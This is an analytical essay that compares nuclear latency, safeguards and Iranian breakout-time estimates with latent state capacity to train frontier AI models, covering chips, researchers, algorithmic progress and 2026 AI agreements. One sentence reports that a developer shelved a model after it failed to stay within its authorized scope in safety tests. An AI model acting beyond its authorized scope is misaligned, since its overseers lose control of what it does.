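# Nuclear latency and hedging as a model for latent frontier AI capacity

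## Making a bomb, training a frontier model, and limiting either

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without a nuclear weapon to produce one fairly quickly. Japan is the standard example, with reactors, a stock of separated plutonium and experienced engineers. Political scientists have studied for decades why some governments keep this capacity on purpose, how long each would need to build a weapon, and how rivals respond in the meantime.

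A state with many AI chips and researchers might agree not to train AI models beyond some limit, and keep its word. It would still have the chips and researchers, so it could train beyond the limit later if it changed its mind. That looks much like the position of a country with a uranium enrichment plant and no weapon. How similar the two cases are depends partly on what it takes to make a bomb and what it takes to train a frontier model.

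### Fissile material, weaponization and delivery

A state that wants a nuclear force needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It then has to build the material into a working device, a step called weaponization. Finally, it needs aircraft or missiles to deliver the device, which usually has to be small and sturdy enough to survive the trip. Work on the three steps can overlap, since a government can develop missiles for years before it has any fissile material.

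Most specialists consider obtaining fissile material the hardest part of making a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, typically with thousands of centrifuges in series. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so it has to be made from uranium-238 in a reactor. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding. Either route takes a large plant, materials and machine tools that exporting countries control, and years of practice. The basic physics of a simple weapon has been public for decades. The American wartime programme spent more than four-fifths of its money on the production sites at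 Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4 per cent on the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Ranking fissile material as the hardest part is only a rule of thumb. Building a warhead that survives re-entry on a long-range missile is also a serious engineering problem, and a state that managed to buy or steal fissile material would not need to produce it.

Both routes are dual use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and military applications. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work of producing weapons material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, the plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 175 atoms in total. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more.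 This calculation ignores losses, but by the standard measure of separation effort, the first stage is still roughly two-thirds of the total. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, since operators can mix the recovered plutonium into fresh reactor fuel.

A country can have nuclear electricity without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Most countries with nuclear power buy enriched fuel abroad and store the spent fuel. An enrichment plant is therefore optional, which is one reason other governments scrutinize any country that builds one.

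### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, to keep them. Every other member promises not to make or otherwise acquire them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have made no such promise under the NPT or a regional treaty, namely those five and five more that belong to no non-proliferation treaty. But Article IV of the NPT affirms members' right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and no article bans enrichment or reprocessing or caps how much plutonium a member may hold. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

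The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without weapons keep their promise, through inspections and reports called safeguards. As Baker describes the system, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the plant's layout with the plans, and leave surveillance equipment behind. The agency's benchmark is the amount from which a state might be able to make one device, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. To detect secret sites, the agency depends on its own limited information and on tips from national intelligence services. It follows up suspicions much more readily in states that have accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol.

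The older form of nuclear safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the rules. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger version. That is encouraging, but there have been only a few known attempts at serious violation, and undiscovered violations would not be counted.

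Safeguards test whether a state has diverted or hidden nuclear material. Even if they worked perfectly, a state could pass every inspection while becoming more able to build a bomb. A state can lawfully run an inspected enrichment plant that makes only reactor fuel, and it will be much closer to a weapon than a neighbour that buys its fuel abroad. Latency under the NPT exists largely because the treaty forbids the weapon but allows much of the capacity to make it. Governments can agree to limit some of that capacity, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped centrifuges and uranium stocks, but the NPT does not oblige them to.

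### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier AI means the models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the term covers different models every few months. Developers make them from compute (AI chips, and the data centres and power to run them), data, algorithms, and people who know how to combine the three. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random when training starts. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and the program adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to success.

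A rule of thumb gives the cost of the first and longest-established stage. If *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of text fragments (tokens), training takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, or FLOP. Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024 and one that the frontier has long since left behind. It had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, each of which managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate the run would take roughly ten weeks without a break.

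Training produces a file. In the usual format, the weights of that model take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it as often as they like and run the model on a modest number of chips, whereas nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium. The equipment for producing a new model is scarce and bulky, so compute is the nearest counterpart to an enrichment plant. It is expensive and hard to make, and a few exporters can restrict it. Baker likewise limits his proposals to training on very large numbers of specialized chips, partly because verification looks relatively feasible there.

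Compute is an imperfect counterpart to plutonium. Physics fixes how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. A treaty threshold in FLOP that covers every dangerous training run one year may therefore miss some the next. Baker accepts this and suggests that the parties would have to update any such threshold.

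Dual use goes further in AI than in the nuclear case. Answering a customer's question takes about 2 × *N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to correct the weights, which adds about 4 × *N*. Operators can often use the same chips to serve customers by day and train at night. The later stages of training are even more like serving, because much of the work consists of generating answers. A big training run needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, and some chips and data centres are suitable only for serving. But the owner of a cluster built for training can switch between the two uses by loading different software. A centrifuge plant that switched from reactor fuel to weapons material would have to run its product through the machines again or rearrange the piping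 between them, and inspectors at a declared site would have a fair chance of noticing.

AI also has no good equivalent of the country that buys its reactor fuel abroad. A state can rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of owning chips, but a customer who rents enough suitable chips can also train models on them. The American government treats rented compute as a loophole for this reason. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

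Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that an independent safety auditor must approve any training run with certain high-risk features, such as compute above a threshold, before it begins. He argues that inspectors could verify such rules with no more difficulty than states have already overcome in nuclear arms control. His claim depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing private data, and on states setting up at least a partial inspection system in advance. Such a rule would resemble the NPT in that it would forbid an activity, in this case certain training runs, but leave in place the chips, data centres and researchers needed for it.

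### International limits on AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states appears to limit the training of frontier models. Governments and companies have reached several other agreements since September.

On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Under the accord, each company is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later write the measures into law. At a meeting on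 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern supervision, so a company could meet all of them and still train as large a model as it liked.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same month, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely. Both say the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", though the American version sets the next exchange for "by November" and the Chinese version for "in November". Specialists interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification mechanism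 at most. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even this would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave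 no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply. Press accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the dialogue promised for November was held separately. The announcement is a shift for a president who had long argued that regulation would hand the lead to China, though there is no text yet to assess.

The broader multilateral talks are about weapons. In Geneva on 21 November, countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, but they did not commit to binding rules. The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a result, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes. Even a strong treaty there would govern how armies use AI but not how models are trained.

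The American chip controls are binding and directly target capacity, but one state imposes them on another that has not agreed to them. The administration that runs them is also divided over their effect. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is building up its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Trump has concluded from the same facts that China will make whatever chips the United States refuses to sell.

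Both countries have many chips, data centres and researchers, both want them for ordinary commercial reasons, and neither has offered to give them up. An agreement to limit training would therefore probably leave them most of the capacity to do it. How would that remaining capacity affect the agreement?

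## What latency is

The effect of leftover capacity on an agreement depends partly on how much each state has. Nuclear scholars have been trying to measure this capacity since the 1970s, and their counts of latent states range from five to nearly fifty.

*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) defines latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the technology it has today. Latency is measured in time, so it comes in degrees. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter sorted the states without nuclear weapons into three groups. Nine of them, including Japan, West Germany and Canada, already had full access to fissile material, and the team thought they could build a bomb within a year. Fifteen had a reactor but would first need a reprocessing plant, which would take about four years. All the others would need at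 least six years.

A state can be latent without wanting a bomb. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering their own enrichment plants in case the fuel supply fails. A latent state also doesn't need to be able to do everything itself, which Sagan calls self-sufficiency. Sagan notes that no nuclear-armed state has ever been self-sufficient. Even the American and Soviet programmes relied on foreign scientists or spies.

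### Counting latent states

To count latent states, researchers have to turn this sliding scale into a yes-or-no test. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, counts a state as latent if it has an operating enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size, from laboratory to commercial. He uses this test because such plants produce fissile material, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to get. He finds 33 latent countries since the 1940s, with about 250 sites between them.

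For an earlier version of the database, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, assuming that a country without one was unlikely to get as far as enrichment. They searched trade journals and other open sources for plants and counted only those confirmed by at least two independent sources. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Later counts differ only slightly. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* now lists 253 plants, and Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, use much the same test and count 32 countries.

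More importantly, 33 is a cumulative count. Only 22 countries had plants in operation in the peak year, 1987. The count also includes ten countries that went on to build weapons. In his review of Fuhrmann's book, Sverre Lodgaard writes that thirteen of the other 23 reached partial latency, meaning they could produce grams of fissile material, and ten reached full latency, meaning they could produce enough for at least one bomb. Yugoslavia is on the list because it had laboratory-scale plants that could separate small amounts of plutonium. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some people would not call that latency, so they record the size of each plant to let other researchers exclude the laboratories, which make up about 40 per cent of the plants.

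Older measures of latency were based on general industrial capacity. Stephen Meyer's 1984 measure used indicators such as steel, electricity and nitric acid production. He had no direct figures for some kinds of expertise, so he took three years of running a research reactor as a sign that a country had nuclear engineers, and a car industry as a sign that it had specialists in explosives and electronics. Richard Stoll later updated Meyer's data but assumed that any state could buy uranium. Nelson and Sprecher used a much stricter test, counting only states without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel in large plants.

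| Measure | What a state needs in order to count | Period | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | Broad industrial indicators and its own uranium | 1982 | 34 |
| Stoll | The same indicators, with uranium assumed available | 1992 | 48 |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | An enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size | 1939–2012, running total | 31 |
| Fuhrmann, full latency only | Fissile material for at least one bomb, but no bomb built | 1939–2012, running total | 10 |
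| Nelson and Sprecher | Large-scale fuel production and no weapons | About 2010 | 5 |

The choice of measure also changes which states count as latent. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke trimmed Meyer's list to seven indicators, and Sagan points out that on their scale Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea. North Korea had already separated plutonium by then, and it tested a weapon five years later. It scored badly because it lacked chemical engineers, nitric acid production and explosives specialists, or at least the industries used as proxies for them. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela got the top score, though none could make fissile material. Sagan thinks these measures capture self-sufficiency more than latency, and the North Korean case seems to support that criticism.

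Fuhrmann's test errs in the other direction, because it can miss an advanced industrial state that currently has no plant. In the first chapter of his book, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Argentina had an active enrichment programme. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, yet he thinks it could plausibly have built a bomb first. He also allows that a highly industrialized state without a plant might now build a weapon in less than a year if it made this its top priority. He keeps the test partly because a working plant makes other governments think about a possible bomb, and nobody was thinking about a Belgian one. That is a good reason in a book about influence, but it doesn't help if the aim is only to measure capacity. The test would also exclude a state that closed its last plant but kept its highly enriched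 uranium, even though that state had already completed the hardest step.

### Equipment and the people who run it

Having the equipment does not guarantee a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends on knowledge that exists in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that documents alone cannot store or transfer. An engineer usually has to learn it by working with someone who already has it.

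The physicists in the wartime American programme expected the bomb itself to be easy to build once they had the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

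Latency can therefore decay. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons designers retire without training successors, a later programme would partly have to reinvent the weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* maintains that some latency will always remain. Both claims can be true, since losing skills would delay a bomb without making it impossible. The length of the delay would depend on the type of bomb. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, whom Fuhrmann quotes, think a crude weapon is less difficult to make than many people believe once the fissile material is in hand. A compact missile warhead is much harder to make.

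Running the plants takes skill too. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose figures Sagan reproduces, counted eighteen countries that had pursued centrifuge enrichment and seven that had succeeded. Some of the others may have stopped for political reasons, so the figures do not show how often a lack of skill was the problem.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management, arguing that nuclear programmes go slowly, and often fail, under rulers who govern through personal favours and face no checks. Romania put the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, in charge of its programme. According to Sagan, she hired scientists mainly for their willingness to promote her for the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Romania still appears in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset, with one plant. North Korea, which Hymans regards as the same kind of regime, did produce a bomb.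 Iraq under Saddam Hussein was corrupt, and its officials exaggerated their progress out of fear, yet inspectors found after the 1991 war that it was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought. Bad management probably slows a programme, but it does not reliably predict failure.

Libya is the clearest case of equipment without capacity. It bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, and a tally of purchases would have put it well ahead of Belgium. But it completed only one small cascade, of nine centrifuges, and had already put its machines into storage when it gave up the programme in 2003. It told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon design. An American commission, quoted by Sagan, later called the country "an inept bungler".

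Japan is nearly the opposite. Its engineers have decades of experience with enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium, but as far as anyone knows, it has no one who has designed a weapon. Outside observers often say that Japan could have a bomb within a year. An internal government study reportedly estimated three to five years, but it assumed a miniaturized warhead on a missile and more plutonium production, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The quality of Japan's engineering makes it reasonable to guess that it could build a weapon, but only its ability to obtain fissile material is well tested.

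### Looking for the fissile material of AI

AI latency is the capacity to produce a model of a stated capability within a stated time, without having one now. A simple count of AI-latent states would need one ingredient to serve as a proxy for all the others. Fissile material can be that proxy for nuclear weapons because no bomb works without it, few states can get it, and producing it takes years in plants that other governments have a fair chance of finding. No ingredient of AI has all of these properties, although chips have several.

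Training a frontier model takes a great many chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes nearly all of those in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A state would need many years to reproduce this supply chain, but much less time to install chips bought from a willing seller. In 2024 the American company xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, whereas the countries that mastered centrifuges took an average of ten years to get to a demonstration plant. Chips are also harder to monitor than centrifuge plants. A very large data centre shows up in satellite images and on the electricity grid, but smugglers can move chips in ordinary freight, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

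Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium because training does not use them up. A state can store enriched uranium for years but cannot store unused chip time, and past computation survives mainly in the weights of the models it was used to train. If a restraint agreement limited training, a model trained right up to the limit would therefore be most like a stock of low-enriched uranium. Its owner would already have legally done much of the work needed to train a model beyond the limit.

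Energy is necessary and fairly easy to observe, but hardly scarce in the same sense. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated that the largest system they knew of in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts, and found that the power needs of leading systems were doubling every year. Many countries generate many times that much power. Getting it to one site is the slow part, because new lines and power stations can take years to build. A government in a hurry could take electricity from other industries, so energy limits how fast a state can expand more than it determines which states are latent.

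Tacit knowledge in AI comes from researchers. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. A team with the same chips and the published method, but no experience of managing a run that size, could waste much of the chips' time. Training such people takes years, but hiring them can take weeks, so AI skills are much more mobile than those of weapons designers, who work in secret for governments. AI knowledge is also less likely to fade, because companies constantly train new models for commercial reasons, which keeps their teams in practice. If models eventually do most of the research, the number of researchers will matter less and the number of chips more.

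Data is necessary too, but much of the text for the first stage of training comes from the public web and costs little to copy. The later stages need examples written by experts and tasks with answers that a program can check. Companies keep these to themselves, and a state without them would lose time. An outsider could not easily see who had them, so data would be a poor basis for a count.

The last ingredient is access to the weights of existing models. Developers of closed models guard their weights closely, but a thief could copy them in hours, and nobody outside the developer might notice. A state can train a model without anyone else's weights. If it obtains the weights of a model at the stated capability, it needs the other ingredients only to run that model. The weights of a weaker model would give it a head start on reaching that capability.

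A test for AI latency would therefore have to assess the amount of compute first and then people. If owning any AI chips were enough, roughly as a single plant of any size is enough for Fuhrmann, nearly every country would be latent. A useful threshold would be one state's control of enough suitable chips to complete a training run of a specified size within a specified time.

### Where the chips and researchers are

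Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance in early 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so the American lead may be smaller than it looks. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the performance, up from about 40 per cent in 2019. A government that wanted to use this capacity would usually have to buy it, rent it or order its owners to cooperate.

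Those shares are by location, and shares by operator look different. In 2025 Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University mapped the sites where cloud companies rent out AI chips and found them in only about 30 countries. American companies operated 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. American companies therefore operate much of the rentable compute in Europe. Similarly, in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres outside China, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November 2026.

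Counting the chips in Abu Dhabi fully toward either the host's latency or that of the United States would overstate what that country could do alone. The host government could send police into the building, but the American operators could lock it out of the software and withdraw their staff, and the US government could block spare parts and new chips. A training run takes months, so a host that seized the chips would need its own people to keep them working. Without them, it would have the same problem as Libya. The operators, in turn, cannot use the site if the host cuts off the power. Nuclear researchers rarely have to decide which country to count a plant for, since only 20 of the 241 plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset have owners in more than one country. In AI, the question affects a large share of the compute outside the United States and China.

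How countries rank on AI researchers depends on the measure, much as the ranking of latent nuclear states does. Digital Science, a research-analytics company, counted about 30,000 active AI researchers in China in 2025, more than in any rival country. It also found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. The American think tank MacroPolo looked only at researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, although 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China. MacroPolo's measure is older but probably closer to what frontier training requires. Neither measure covers the many company researchers who no longer publish.

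Any such count may not last, because many researchers work outside the country where they studied and could move home. So far most of the best-known ones have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. A war or a change in visa policy could change where researchers work much faster than either country could train replacements.

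### Latent with respect to what?

People will more or less understand the claim that Japan is latent even if it doesn't specify a target, though the two estimates for Japan show that omitting the target is risky. In AI, a claim of latency has no definite meaning without a target, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling and the frontier keeps advancing.

Take a fixed capability first. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a run needs *n*₀ chips today, the number needed to finish it in the same time *t* months from now is

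*n*(*t*) = *n*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

At this rate, a training run like Llama 3.1's, which used 16,000 chips, would need only 2,000 of the same chips two years later. A state that bought no chips in those two years would still have become much more latent with respect to that model, provided it had access to the better methods. Dozens of organizations that could not have trained the model in 2024 could do so by 2026.

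Reaching the frontier, by contrast, gets harder for a state that stops buying chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. If a state owned the world's largest system and then stopped buying, it would have 2^(−*t*/9) of the new leader's performance after *t* months, or about 16 per cent after two years. Better methods do not help it catch up if the leader has them too. With the same chips, the state has therefore become less latent for the frontier and more latent for the other target. Both trends come from past data and could slow down, but the two targets would diverge even at half these rates.

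A restraint agreement would set a fixed limit. As long as research on AI methods continued, every member would become more able to cross that limit each year, even if they all complied and froze their stocks of chips.

Whether a state that can only adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, is latent also depends on the stated target. Such a state may have a few hundred chips and a competent university department. It is not latent for the capabilities of the models it has downloaded, because it already has them. It is latent for whatever further training can add, which may be a good deal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, drawn largely from its large model R1, to train much smaller open models, which became markedly better at mathematics and programming. For a frontier model the state has almost no latency. Its position would improve whenever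 a foreign company released a better model, and would stop improving if the releases stopped. In Sagan's terms, the state depends completely on others but is still very close to modest targets.

A developer that has trained a model but not released it already has the capability, although this can look like latency from outside because the public has nothing new to use. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI still had a working copy of the trained model. Fuhrmann similarly classes Israel as a nuclear power from 1967, when it was widely thought to have assembled its first bomb, even though it has never confirmed having one.

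OpenAI is a company, so the American government does not automatically have the model and might have to request or compel access. But nobody would need to train anything, because the model already exists. Its training would already have breached an agreement that forbade training a model of that capability, whereas OpenAI would still be complying with an agreement that forbade only its release.

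## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to pursue it. It can be estimated for Japan, which the NPT bars from building a bomb, and likewise for a member of an agreement that forbids AI training beyond some limit. It became the central number in the nuclear negotiations with Iran because other governments wanted to know whether they would have time to react. An estimate of breakout time means little unless it specifies which milestone counts as the end.

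### Where the clock stops

Nuclear breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, analysts normally use the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Turning the material into a working bomb takes longer, and building a warhead that fits on a missile takes longer still.

American estimates for Iran show how far apart these end points are. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran probably needed less than a week to produce the material for a first bomb. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, had told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to make an actual weapon once it had the material. In June 2025 CNN reported that American intelligence agencies believed Iran was up to three years from being able to build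 a bomb and deliver it to a target of its choice. All three estimates could be right because they have different end points.

Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, before it has built one, because producing the material is roughly the last step that outsiders can count on seeing and interrupting. Enrichment happens in large plants where inspectors can measure the uranium, whereas a team can work on the weapon itself in ordinary-looking buildings. Once a state has moved weapons-grade material out of a known plant, other governments may not be able to find it again.

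Because of this choice, breakout time describes something close to a worst case. It assumes that the government has already decided to build a bomb, that its machines work without serious trouble, and that one bomb's worth of material is worth the risk. Most governments would probably want several bombs, although that would not have delayed Iran much. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told Congress in June 2025 that Iran could make material for one bomb in about a week and for up to ten in three weeks. Breakout time also usually covers only the plants that outsiders know about. A secret plant might take years to build, but if nobody discovered it, other states would get no warning.

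North Korea is probably the closest thing to a real test of breakout time. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and claimed by the middle of 2003 to have extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods. Its first nuclear test came in October 2006. The breakout took almost four years if measured to that test, but only about half a year if measured to the extraction of the plutonium, assuming the claim was true.

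### Iran and the one-year target

Breakout time estimates for uranium depend mainly on how much enriched uranium a state has, how highly enriched it is, and how fast its plants can enrich it further. The calculation is essentially the remaining separation work divided by the rate at which the plants can do it. A highly enriched stock shortens the time most, because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. More or better centrifuges also shorten it by raising the rate.

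In October 2013 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent and a larger stock of reactor-grade material. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 1.0 to 1.6 months. Under an interim deal that November, Iran agreed to dilute or convert the 20 per cent material. By April 2015 the White House put breakout time at two to three months. The two estimates come from different analysts, so the change in the stock may not explain the whole difference. President Barack Obama gave a longer estimate in March 2013, when he told Israeli television that Iran would need "over a year or so" to develop a nuclear weapon, but he was talking about a finished weapon rather than just the uranium for one.

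For the 2015 deal, the American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least one year, lasting at least ten years. A year was supposed to leave enough time to detect a breakout, try diplomacy and sanctions, and use force if those failed. The figure was a judgement about the response window, the time other governments would need to act, rather than a technical threshold.

The deal reached the target by limiting all three quantities. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and for ten years it could enrich uranium only with 5,060 of its oldest type. For fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the form that centrifuges process), enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. To get under that cap, it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia in December 2015. It also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have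 produced plutonium, and accepted the Additional Protocol and continuous monitoring of its stored centrifuges. The monitoring did not make breakout slower, but it made early detection more likely, and late detection would leave little of the year for a response.

Critics questioned the one-year figure. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the time could be about seven months if Iran quickly reinstalled the more advanced centrifuges the deal had put into storage. The estimate therefore depended partly on how fast technicians could reconnect the machines, which nobody outside Iran could know precisely. Obama conceded in an April 2015 interview that by about the deal's thirteenth year, with advanced centrifuges allowed again, breakout time might shrink almost to zero.

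Breakout time shrank much sooner. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. It started enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks in July 2024, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated less than a week in May 2025. Throughout this roughly fiftyfold drop, American intelligence agencies said publicly that they did not believe Iran had decided to build a weapon.

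### Iran since the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again from 28 February 2026. When the June 2025 attack began, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. By the agency's benchmark, the 60 per cent stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

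These are still the best figures available, and they describe the stock on 13 June 2025. The material probably survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in June 2026 that most people believed it was still near Isfahan, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. But his inspectors have not seen it since the bombing. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes satellite images of regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but the images cannot show whether the vehicles took any of it away.

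Less is known about Iran's capacity to enrich the material further. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged three of its four declared enrichment plants. Iran declared the fourth on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian officials have said that the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is some evidence against a rapid breakout, but work in a tunnel or at an unidentified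 site would be hard to detect by satellite.

The number of centrifuges is also unknown, as it was before the war. Since February 2021, Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Even the short estimates of 2023 to 2025 therefore covered only the machines at declared plants, and Iran could have had others in storage.

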